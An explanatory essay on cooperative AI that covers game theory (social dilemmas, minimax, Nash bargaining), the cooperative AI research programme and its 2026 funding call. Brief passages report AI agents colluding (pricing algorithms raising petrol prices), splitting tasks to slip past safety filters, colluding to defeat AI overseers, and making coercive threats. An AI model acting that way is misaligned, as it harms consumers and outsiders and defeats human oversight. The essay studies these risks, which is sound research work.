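# Designing AI systems whose objectives let every party gain

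## What makes an interaction zero-sum or positive-sum

AI systems that schedule deliveries, bid in auctions or negotiate contracts act on someone's behalf, and they increasingly deal with AI systems that act for others. Designing such systems for mutual gain means choosing their objectives, training and rules of interaction so that everyone involved can end up better off. The subject draws on machine learning and on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions to pursue an objective. A *party* is any person, firm or AI system whose gains and losses count.

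In a *zero-sum* interaction, such as a game of chess, one side can gain only what the other loses. An interaction is *positive-sum* if it has at least one outcome that every party prefers to its *fallback*, which is what that party gets if they don't cooperate. An ordinary sale is positive-sum because the buyer would rather have the goods than the money, and the seller would rather have the money. The parties may still fail to reach such an outcome, and much of the work on cooperation between AI systems starts from this problem.

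Game theory first developed around the zero-sum case. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used Robinson Crusoe to explain why economics needed a new kind of mathematics. Alone on the island, Crusoe controls every choice that affects the result, so he only has to find the best one. A trader in a market also wants the best result, but it depends partly on other people, who are trying to anticipate what the trader will do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". They analyzed games of three or more players in terms of the coalitions that players might form. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), the mathematician John Nash left coalitions out and defined equilibrium for any finite game, whatever the mix of interests. The economist Thomas Schelling then argued in *The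 Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that most real conflicts involve both opposed and shared interests.

### The depot game

Two delivery firms, A and B, run electric vans from a shared charging depot. Each firm has a scheduling agent that picks one of two charging plans every evening. It can spread its vans' demand across the night, which delays some of its own vans but leaves power for the other firm's. Or it can grab the peak by plugging in all its vans as soon as they return. To *cooperate* is to take the action that serves the joint gain, and to *defect* is to take the one that serves oneself but harms the others. Here, spreading is cooperation and grabbing is defection. Neither agent knows the other's plan when it picks its own.

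| | B cooperates (spreads) | B defects (grabs) |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates (spreads)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects (grabs)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, higher being better. All the numbers come from one rule. Write *a* = 1 if A's agent cooperates and *a* = 0 if it defects, and define *b* in the same way for B's agent. Then

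A's payoff = 1 − *a* + 2*b*

and B's payoff is 1 − *b* + 2*a*. An agent that cooperates costs its own firm 1 and hands the other firm 2.

A's agent controls only the term −*a*, which is 0 if it defects and −1 if it cooperates. Defection is therefore the *dominant* action, meaning it gives a higher payoff than any alternative no matter what the others choose. The same holds for B, so two agents that each look after their own firm will both grab the peak, and each firm gets 1.

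Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. (Nash called this an "equilibrium point".) An agent that switched to spreading while the other kept defecting would lower its firm's payoff from 1 to 0. None of the other three cells is an equilibrium, because in each of them a cooperating agent could add 1 to its firm's payoff by defecting.

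A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is one, since both firms go from 1 to 2. Moving from mutual cooperation to A's lone defection is not, because B drops from 2 to 0. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. It is also the only outcome that neither agent has a reason to leave by itself, even though both firms would agree to leave it together.

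An interaction with this structure is a *social dilemma*: each party does better by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The depot game is a version of the best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma. In an example Nash published in 1951, both players get 1 if they cooperate, a lone defector gains 10 while the other player loses 10, and both get −1 if both defect, which is the only equilibrium. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) adds the condition that mutual cooperation should also beat taking turns at exploiting each other. The depot game meets this condition, because firms that alternated between 3 and 0 would average 1.5 a night, against 2 from steady cooperation.

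### Why adding up payoffs misleads

The name "positive-sum" suggests a test, which is to add the payoffs in each cell and see whether the total can grow. The test correctly classifies the depot game as positive-sum, since the total is 2 if neither agent cooperates, 3 if one does and 4 if both do. However, this result depends on a choice of units that nobody has justified.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from a person's choices. Someone who likes C best, B least, and A somewhere in between chooses between A for certain and a gamble that yields C with probability *p* and B otherwise. The value of *p* at which the person is indifferent measures how far A sits along the scale from B to C. This scale has no fixed zero or unit, so multiplying all of one person's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged,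 just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also stated explicitly that the method does not allow comparisons between different people.

If firm B reports its payoffs in units a tenth the size, all its numbers grow tenfold. The total is then 22 if both agents cooperate, 11 if both defect, 3 if A alone grabs the peak and 30 if B alone does. A planner who maximised the total would now have B exploit A every night, although nothing at the depot has changed. Rescaling can also make a zero-sum game look as if it isn't one. If a chess win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the players' scores always add up to zero. Tripling Black's numbers makes the totals vary between −2 and 2, but the players still can't both gain.

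We can avoid this by asking whether some outcome is better than the fallback for A on A's own scale and for B on B's own scale. Stretching or shifting either scale doesn't change the answer. In the depot game, the fallback is mutual defection, and (2, 2) is better than (1, 1) for both firms. This is still true when the second firm's payoffs are multiplied by 10, which changes the outcomes to (2, 20) and (1, 10).

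Totals are meaningful under the stronger assumption that every participant wants money and that money passes freely between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern openly adopted this assumption as a simplification. If both firms measure their payoffs in dollars and can pay each other, they can divide a total of 4 however they like. Nash thought it "unnecessarily restrictive" to assume that payoffs are transferable or even comparable. If side payments are possible, they can be included in the game as moves. For AI systems, it seems safer not to assume that payoffs are comparable or transferable, since agents' reward scales are often just conventions their designers chose.

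The fallback test also has a weakness, because its result depends on which fallback is used. Schelling observed that bargaining may start from the status quo and look for gains to both sides, or it may involve threats of damage, as in a strike or extortion. If A's agent could shut the depot down and leave both firms with −5, the outcome (3, 0) would be a gain for B as well when measured from that fallback. A party that can make the fallback worse can make almost any settlement look mutually beneficial, so a claim of mutual gain depends on an accurate account of what would have happened otherwise.

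### From pure conflict to shared interest

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places interactions on a line from pure common interest, where whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too, to pure conflict, where one agent's gain always goes with another's loss. Interactions between these ends, such as the depot game, are *mixed-motive*, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar division, which it traces to Schelling. It reserves the word "opponent" for zero-sum games and otherwise uses "co-player".

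By far the most games fall in the middle region, between completely opposed and completely shared interests. If two players have two actions each, and only the order in which they rank the four outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Schelling made a stronger claim about real conflicts, writing that completely opposed interests would arise in a war of extermination, "otherwise not even in war". Even enemies usually share an interest in avoiding some outcomes, and winning such a conflict means gaining by one's own values rather than finishing ahead of the adversary.

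In the preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had been Britain's defence minister. Strachey had always known that conflict could exist alongside common interest, but had thought the two could be separated. In the depot game, they cannot be, because when a firm spreads demand, the same act creates the other firm's gain and exposes the firm itself. The firms therefore cannot set the conflict aside and deal with the common interest first.

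Small changes to the payoffs produce different problems. If grabbing the peak alone yields 1 instead of 3, perhaps because the depot has capped each firm's power, cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation (2 against 1), while defection is still the best reply to defection (1 against 0). This is a *stag hunt*, where the problem is trust, because each agent wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) gives the example of two generals who both prefer peace and will prepare for it as long as each thinks the other is doing the same.

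If we restore the 3 but simultaneous grabbing trips the depot's breaker, so that mutual defection gives each agent −1, the game becomes *Chicken*. Each agent wants to grab only if the other holds back. In two of the equilibria, exactly one agent grabs. In the third, each grabs at random half the time, so the breaker trips one night in four. According to Baumann, agents may defect out of greed in Chicken, out of fear of an uncooperative partner in a stag hunt, and out of both in a prisoner's dilemma. (Baumann uses "social dilemma" more broadly than we did above, to cover all three games.) A designer who has measured the payoffs badly may therefore address the wrong motive. For instance, a cap on what a lone grabber can take removes greed but not fear.

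Agents that have agreed to cooperate may still disagree about the terms. For example, one timetable might give the firms 2.5 and 1.5, while another gives them 1.5 and 2.5. Both firms do better under either timetable than under the fallback, but each prefers a different one. They face a bargaining problem over how to divide the surplus. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that any agreement is better for both sides than none, but that two parties can fail to reach one if they irrevocably commit to incompatible demands.

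In a game of pure common interest, the opposite extreme from a zero-sum game, the agents only have to match each other's choices. Schelling tried games like this on students and colleagues. In one, two people each name a positive whole number, and both win a prize if they name the same one. Most people say 1 because it stands out, although the payoffs don't favor it over any other number.

Pure conflict is fragile as well as rare. Suppose both firms want a single prime charging slot, worth 10 to A and 1 to B, and a coin toss would decide who gets it. Their interests in the slot alone are exactly opposed. But if A pays B 3 to give way, A nets 7 instead of an average of 5 from the coin toss, and B gets 3 instead of 0.5. More generally, Dafoe and colleagues point out that an action that benefits another player at some loss to the player who takes it can create common interest in a game that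 had none, as long as the two players' utilities are not perfectly opposed.

Adding a third player has a similar effect. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that in a zero-sum game of three players, any two who combine against the third can secure an advantage. Suppose firms A, B and C divide six hours of fast charging by majority vote, and each gets two hours if no division wins a majority. A and B can vote themselves three hours each and leave C with nothing. The total is fixed, so the game is zero-sum for the three together, but A and B each gain an hour. Their alliance is not secure, because C can offer A four hours and keep two, which A and C both prefer. Cooperation at the expense of others who have no say in it is called *collusion*. Whether an interaction is positive-sum therefore depends on which parties are counted.

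### Why AI research began with chess, Go and poker

Much of the celebrated work on AI systems that face other players has been on games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues list backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and the strategy game StarCraft. They also found that when machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cited multi-agent work, around 10 to 15 per cent of those citations were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent for economics and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research. They suggest this is because two-player zero-sum games are unusually tractable. The reason for that tractability goes back to a theorem von Neumann published in 1928.

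The theorem concerns *mixed strategies*, in which a player chooses at random among actions with fixed probabilities. Let *x* be the first player's mixed strategy, *y* the second's, and *u*(*x*, *y*) the average amount that the second player pays the first. The *minimax theorem* states that

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*).

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee, whatever the second does. The right side is the least to which the second player can hold the first. Because the two are equal, the game has a single *value*, and each player can guarantee doing no worse than that value. Forgó (2004) credits von Neumann with the first proof that two-person zero-sum games have an equilibrium.

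A small game shows how the guarantee works. Two players each say "left" or "right". If both say left, the second pays the first 2. If both say right, the second pays the first 1. If they differ, the first pays the second 1. Suppose the first player says left with probability 0.4. Against "left" the first player's average is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, and against "right" it is −0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. The first player therefore earns 0.2 a round on average whatever the second does, without having to predict the second's choices. The second player can hold the first to that average by also saying left with probability 0.4, so 0.2 is the value of the game.

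Two-player zero-sum games have another property, which Nash called interchangeability. If a game has several equilibria, each player can choose a strategy from any of them, and the result is still an equilibrium. Nash had noted in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that each player's expected payoff is also the same in every equilibrium. So the players don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

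This is close to ideal for someone building a game-playing AI. There is one number to aim for, and a linear program can compute it in principle, though not in practice for a game the size of Go. The system can train against copies of itself, and an equilibrium strategy it finds this way also guarantees it at least that amount against an unfamiliar opponent, and possibly more if the opponent plays badly.

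Some of this still holds when both sides can gain. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, and a player can still work out what it can guarantee itself. In the depot game that amount is 1, which an agent secures by defecting. But playing safe may now leave both players with less than they could have had. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than the equilibrium, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the depot game, cautious play leads to the only equilibrium, which gives each firm half of what it would get if both cooperated.

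Interchangeability can fail even when the players have no conflict. In another of Nash's examples, each player picks one of two actions. If the actions match, both players get 1, and if they do not, both lose 10. Matching on either action is an equilibrium, but if the players follow different equilibria, both lose 10. Tossing coins is a third equilibrium, with an average payoff of −4.5 each. It is also the cautious strategy, the one that maximises a player's guaranteed average payoff, yet it is far worse than matching. Players also lose the protection against each other's mistakes, because when one of two matched players slips, the other's payoff falls from 1 to −10.

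When players prefer different equilibria, they also face a bargaining problem. Nash gave an example in which matching on one pair of actions gives the players payoffs of 1 and 2, matching on the other gives them 2 and 1, and a mismatch leaves both with a loss. Both pairs are equilibria, so the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one they will play. Nash noted that players in empirical tests tended towards the first, probably because a player who aims for it risks losing only 1, while a player who aims for the other risks losing 4. In a passage that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes, Schelling argued that nobody can deduce from the payoffs alone what understanding two players will reach, any more than one can prove formally that a joke is funny, and he advised running experiments to find out.

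## The cooperative AI research programme and where a designer can intervene

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, set out to correct AI research's emphasis on chess, Go and poker. An agent can't learn to cooperate from a two-player zero-sum game, and problems of trust and commitment arise only when the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. The researchers also thought the work should start early, because much cooperation relies on vocabularies, norms and protocols that the parties inherit, and AI systems deployed without considering this could lock everyone into a poor equilibrium.

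They called the proposed field *cooperative AI* and defined it as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It takes the parties' preferences as given, unlike *alignment*, which aims to make an AI system pursue what its *principal* (the person or organisation it acts for) intends. Alignment concerns one principal and one machine, while cooperative AI concerns several principals whose interests all count. Success at alignment doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the depot game, both agents grab the peak because each is perfectly aligned with its own firm.

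### Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions

Dafoe and colleagues sorted the skills that cooperation needs into four groups and used a small game to show where each one matters.

*Understanding* means predicting what others will do, often by knowing what they want. Suppose two researchers, Row and Column, each choose problem C or problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row only wants to work on the same problem as Column, and gets 1 if they do, −0.1 for working alone on C, and 0 for working alone on D. Row should choose C only if the chance that Column will choose C is above about 52 per cent. If Row knows Column's preferences, both choose C and each gets 1. If Row guesses wrongly and chooses D, Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5.

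More understanding can also hurt cooperation. If two firms know that the depot will close after ten nights, both agents will grab on the last night, so neither has anything to lose by grabbing on the ninth, and so on back to the first. This reasoning reaches the first night only if each agent knows that the other knows, and so on for ten levels, so cooperation can survive when their knowledge is shallower.

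*Communication* is enough to bring about cooperation in a stag hunt, because an agent that announces "I will spread" has an incentive to do so once the other believes it. In Chicken, an agent that hears "I will grab" may do better to pretend it didn't hear. In the depot game, communication achieves nothing because defection is dominant.

Cooperation in that game requires commitment, and the form of the commitment matters. If A's agent binds itself to spread no matter what, B's agent grabs and collects 3. If A's agent binds itself to spread if and only if B's agent spreads, B's agent gets 2 by spreading and 1 by grabbing, so it spreads. Conditional commitments are harder to build because the agent must bind itself to a pattern of behaviour instead of a single act.

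*Institutions* are the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape an interaction from outside. They can change the payoffs directly, or link one game to the next so that a player who grabs too much now faces consequences later. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions is the harder and more important problem.

### When the players are software

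Game theorists mostly had people, firms and states in mind, which no one can copy or read line by line. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) asked how the theory changes when the players are programs.

They first showed that a slight misalignment can ruin a joint effort. Two agents provide a service together, and each picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the weaker part, and the public cares only about this overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose lower, 2 each if they tie, and nothing for the agent that chose higher. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The same incentive exists at every level *k* above 0, where matching gives an agent *k* + 2 and undercutting by one gives it (*k* − 1) + 4 = *k* + 3. The only equilibrium is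 for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents arbitrarily close to perfect alignment, but the only equilibrium is still for both to choose 0.

Software agents also have ways to cooperate that people lack. Two firms may well run copies of the same agent. An agent that knows it faces a copy of itself at the depot might reason that both will act alike, so it should spread, because it gets 2 if both spread and 1 if both grab. Under the standard analysis, one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so grabbing still yields more. Philosophers have argued over this since 1969, and Conitzer and Oesterheld found little guidance in that literature on how to build a learning system that reasons either way.

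Programs can also read each other's code. In the simplest scheme, each firm submits a program that cooperates if the other firm's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither firm can gain by submitting something else, but both programs defect if they differ by even one line. Oesterheld proposed a more robust program, which cooperates outright with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the nested runs cooperates outright and every run above it copies that choice. At the depot, a firm that submitted an always-grab program against this one would get 3 one time in a hundred and 1 the rest, an average of 1.02, compared with the 2 it would get by cooperating.

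Simulation can create trust in another way. Suppose one agent can send $10 to a second, which triples on the way, and the second can return part of the $30. A self-interested second agent keeps everything, so the first sends nothing. But if the first agent can simulate the second beforehand, the second can't tell whether it is in the simulation or the real exchange. It may then do best to return a good share in case it is in the simulation.

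These results show that good equilibria exist, but not that agents will find them. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in experiments, both in repeated games and in games between programs that read each other's code. They regard the choice among equilibria as a neglected problem that affects the whole agenda.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

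A designer also needs to know how multi-agent systems can fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies these failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but fail to reach it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian convention. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The set-up made failure likely, since the two models had learned incompatible rules, but it does show that agents that are each competent in their own setting can be dangerous together.

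Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* to mean any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that leaves a Pareto improvement unused, so mutual grabbing at the depot counts even if nobody fights. Another example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They also cite an experiment by Piatti and colleagues (2024), in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models prevented the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. Those models are now old, but Hammond and colleagues doubt that progress alone will solve the problem. Better communication should reduce miscoordination, but a more capable agent may simply be better at pursuing its own side's interest.

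One example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms appear to have learned to keep prices high at drivers' expense. A designer who removes every obstacle to cooperation therefore risks replacing conflict with collusion.

### The programme in 2026

The main organisation devoted to the field is the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. It made one of its early grants, of $500,000, to Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. The foundation appointed its first chief executive in September 2026.

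The programme's largest recent step was a joint call for research proposals on 11 June. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), the partners will provide up to $10 million in total, in grants capped at either $300,000 or $1 million. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic funder, and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government funder. Google's charitable arm is also contributing. Applications closed in August, and the partners expected to name the recipients in autumn but do not appear to have announced any awards by early December.

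The agenda in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* starts from the lack of realistic test environments. The funders want environments where many agents built on leading models interact for long periods with tools, memory and budgets. They also want to know how a group's abilities depend on its size and connections, and whether agents can do dangerous things together that none can do alone, such as splitting up a task so that no single agent's safety filter catches it. Questions about infrastructure include what identity an agent should have if its owner can copy it or merge it with another, and how agents can make binding commitments when no third party enforces them. Other projects would detect covert coordination, trace failures to particular agents, and build circuit breakers for unstable networks.

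The programme has narrowed since 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues wanted to raise cooperative ability in general and to build tools that help people cooperate with one another. The 2026 call excludes such tools and accepts work on general cooperative ability only if it has a clear safety motivation. It also excludes simple games unless the applicant has a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents, so the depot game alone would not qualify.

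### What a designer can change, and who controls it

An agent's behaviour depends on what it is trying to maximise, on the game it is in, and on how it learned to play. Write *u* for the agent's objective, *G* for the rules of the interaction (the available actions, what each agent can see, and what follows from each combination of actions) and *L* for the training process. The agent's strategy is then

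*s* = *L*(*u*, *G*).

To get different behaviour in the same circumstances, someone has to change the objective, the rules or the training. Different people usually control each of these.

The firm that deploys an agent sets its objective, within limits set by the developer of the underlying model. Suppose both firms measure their payoffs in dollars and firm A tells its agent to maximise the two firms' total. Spreading adds 1 to that total, so the agent now spreads. But A doesn't control B's agent, and if that agent still maximises only B's payoff, A gets 0 and B gets 3. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect changing objectives to help little when self-interested developers build their agents independently. In some games, however, principals can give their agents objectives that differ from their own and be sure that nobody will be worse off.

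The depot's owner, by contrast, can't change either firm's objective, but it can charge 1.5 for grabbing the peak. If the other agent spreads, grabbing then yields 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from spreading. If the other agent grabs, grabbing yields −0.5, which is less than the 0 from spreading. Two entirely selfish agents will now both spread. Platform owners, exchanges and regulators have this kind of power, and the parties can sometimes create it for themselves by contract. It covers only actions that the owner can observe and charge for.

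The developer mainly controls training, choosing the data, the learning algorithm and the partners an agent practises with. Suppose the game repeats every evening and each agent remembers the previous nights. An agent that practises against partners who always grab will learn to grab. If its partners spread until someone grabs and then grab for ever, an agent that grabs on the first night gets 3 that night and at most 1 a night afterwards. After three nights it has at most 5, whereas spreading every night would have earned it 6. The objective and the rules are the same in both cases, and only the practice partners differ. A developer that supplies both firms can shape both agents this way, while a firm that rents a finished model may be able to change little beyond its instructions.

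The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, a guide for funding applicants, excludes work in which agents share rewards or which needs control over how every agent is designed or trained. This leaves out easier cases, such as a company that runs all the agents in its own warehouse and can change them all at once. Applicants who propose new rules have a stronger proposal if they can name the kind of institution that would impose them. This is sensible, because a rule that would make everyone better off is of little use if nobody has the authority to introduce it.

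### Skills that also serve coercion

Suppose again that A's agent can shut the depot down, leaving both firms with −5. The same commitment technology that lets it bind itself to "I will spread if you spread" probably also lets it bind itself to "I will shut the depot unless you spread while I grab". If B's agent believes the threat, it gives way, since 0 is better than −5, and A gets 3.

Dafoe and colleagues conceded that this problem affects most of their programme. Understanding what another party wants also reveals where it is vulnerable. An agent that learns to send messages others will trust also learns something useful for deceiving them. Successful cooperation may also harm outsiders, as when reputation systems help criminals trade with strangers. Designers cannot simply remove coercion, because cooperation often depends on the threat of punishment, and competition between groups has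 been one of the main drivers of cooperation within them.

They support going ahead on the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and that harm to others is only a second-order effect. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them, much as chess lessons for both players leave the balance between them unchanged, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also argue that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better historically than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones.

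The argument about cancelling out seems the strongest of these, but it requires the skills to be widespread, and an agent from a leading laboratory may meet much weaker agents. It also works better for threats that only transfer money than for threats that destroy something. For the destructive threats, Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence. The first argument is weaker than it sounds because a second-order effect can still be larger than a first-order one. The historical record mostly shows which structures outlasted their rivals and contains little evidence of how the outsiders fared.

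The Cooperative AI Foundation treats the riskiest methods as potentially dual-use. These include opponent shaping (training an agent to take account of how its behaviour changes what others learn) and schemes in which agents reward or punish each other. The Foundation declines projects that it judges would add more risk than benefit. AI safety provides another reason for caution. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that some methods for keeping AI systems safe depend on competition between them, and Hammond and colleagues warn that systems which learn to collude could defeat AI overseers.

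Some skills may favour cooperation over coercion, and Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for these first. For example, an agent can ignore a channel for cheap talk if listening doesn't benefit it. A contract that needs both signatures is safer than a device that lets one agent bind itself alone, because B would never sign A's threat to shut the depot. But this protects only the parties who must sign. A and B could still sign an agreement to keep a third firm's vans away from the chargers.

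## Deciding what counts as a gain for every party

A designer who wants everyone to benefit has to start by listing the parties. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model name everyone involved in a situation, list ways of handling it, and simulate a negotiation to find out what each person would accept. This method can protect only the people on the list, and harm to anyone outside the agreement needs a separate check.

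The second step is to specify each party's fallback. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over its tariff on European goods while it prepares to join. If the talks fail, the country keeps its present tariff and stays outside the Union, so its fallback must include both.

Third, the designer discards every option that leaves any party worse off than its fallback. An agreement needs everyone's consent, as Kıbrıs notes, so any party can bring about the fallback by refusing. People affected by an AI system often cannot refuse, because they may never hear that two agents struck a deal. In that case, the designer has to apply the test for them.

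The last step is to choose among the remaining options. Theorists have proposed several rules for this, and different rules often lead to different choices.

### The sum, the product and the minimum

Suppose firms A and B can run the depot under one of four timetables. The table gives each firm's gain over its fallback.

| Timetable | A's gain | B's gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
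| K | 11 | −1 | 10 | – | −1 |
| L | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| M | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| N | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

A *welfare function* turns the parties' gains into a single score, so a designer can rank the options. If A gains *g* and B gains *h*, the *utilitarian* rule maximises the sum, *g* + *h*. The *Nash* rule maximises the product, *g* × *h*. The *egalitarian* rule, also called *maximin*, maximises the smaller of *g* and *h*.

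K has the largest sum, but it leaves B worse off, so the third step removes it. Of the remaining three, L has the largest sum, M has the largest product, and N is best under maximin.

The main objection to the sum is that it doesn't show who gets the gains. If the firms can rotate timetables, a planner who maximised the sum would run K five nights a week and M on the other two. A would average about 9.3 a night and B would average exactly zero, which just passes the fallback test. Du and colleagues suggest reporting a measure of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, next to the total. That would show the inequality, but someone would still have to decide how much to accept.

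Maximin has the opposite fault. It selects N, which gives B 0.5 more than M does but gives A 2 less, and it would still select N if M gave A 5,000.

The product of the two gains depends on proportional changes in each. Moving from N to M raises A's gain by 67 per cent and cuts B's by 17 per cent, so the product rises. Moving from M to L raises A's gain by 40 per cent and cuts B's by 60 per cent, so the product falls. This looks like a sensible compromise, although the objections to it are harder to see.

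Discarding K also gives up the largest total. If both firms count their gains in dollars and A can pay B 6 under K, each gains 5. That is at least as good as M for A and better for B, and all three rules now favour it. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) explains that when there is money to divide, the Nash rule first compensates each party for giving up its fallback and then splits the surplus equally. Here B gets 1 to cover its loss and half of the remaining 10, which adds up to the payment of 6. The sum can't determine the payment, because any transfer leaves the total at 10. B also needs some assurance that A will pay, such as an enforceable contract.

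### How the fallback can settle the result

In the depot game, both firms gain from cooperation if the fallback is both grabbing, which is worth 1 to each. But suppose A had the depot to itself until last month and got 3 a night. If A insists on 3 as its fallback, no outcome in the game is a gain for A, so the firms have nothing to bargain over.

Smaller changes can also alter the choice between timetables. If another depot offers B a deal worth 2 more than its old fallback, B's gain from every timetable falls by 2, and B would now do better to leave than to accept L. If instead A can threaten to block B's vans when the talks fail, which would leave B 3 worse off, B's gain from every timetable rises by 3, although the timetables haven't changed.

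| B's fallback | Sum picks | Product picks | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | L | M | N |
| 2 higher, after an outside offer | M | N | N |
| 3 lower, after A's threat | K | L | M |

The threat moves every rule's choice in A's favour. It even makes K eligible again, because K now counts as a gain of 2 for B, even though it leaves B 1 worse off than if A had never made the threat. A threat is weaker if it also hurts the party making it. If blocking B's vans would lower A's own fallback by 1, the product rule selects M again.

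In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended bargaining theory to cover threats. In this version, each party first chooses what it will do if talks fail, and the two threats together set the fallback. Each party therefore wants a threat that would hurt the other side much more than it would hurt the party making it.

Whether a designer should accept such a fallback depends on what the calculation is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a bargaining rule to predict what negotiators will do and to recommend what they should do. A prediction has to include threats that the parties can credibly make, but a recommendation that includes them rewards the ability to do harm. For recommendations, it therefore seems better to measure gains from what would have happened if the parties had left each other alone.

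### The axioms behind the Nash product

Nash didn't start from the product. He wrote down four conditions, or axioms, that a bargaining rule should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. Kıbrıs gives them as follows:

- *Pareto optimality*: the chosen agreement leaves no room for a Pareto improvement.
- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally.
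- *Scale invariance*: changing the units or the zero point of one party's payoffs doesn't change the agreement.
- *Contraction independence*: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, the parties keep it.

For two parties, the proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains. Scale invariance lets us set the fallback at (0, 0) and this agreement at (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1. We can therefore enlarge the problem to include every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. Swapping the parties leaves this larger problem unchanged, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require the rule to choose (1, 1). By contraction independence, removing the added options can't change the choice, so the rule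 must also choose (1, 1) in the original problem.

The proof assumes that the parties can agree on lotteries. In the timetable example, allowing lotteries (or rotation) leaves the Nash choice at M.

Contraction independence is the disputed axiom. Suppose a negotiation between A and B can end in gains of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (7.5, 7.5), or in a lottery over these. The Nash rule picks (7.5, 7.5). If a new option worth (10, 7) appears, the rule switches to it, because the product of the gains rises from 56.25 to 70. B is now worse off, although every earlier option is still available and B's best possible result is still 10. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to this in 1975 and proposed that each party should get the same fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable agreement. With the new option, their rule gives each party about 7.7 through a lottery. A defender of the Nash rule can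 reply that its switch raises A's gain by a third and lowers B's by only 7 per cent.

The objection that matters most to a designer is probably that a risk-averse party gets a smaller share. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two agents divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. The first agent's utility is its share, *x*. The second is risk-averse, and its utility is the square root of its share. The Nash rule maximises *x*√(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is two thirds. The second agent gets only a third of the pie because it is less willing to risk getting nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it about 38 per cent.

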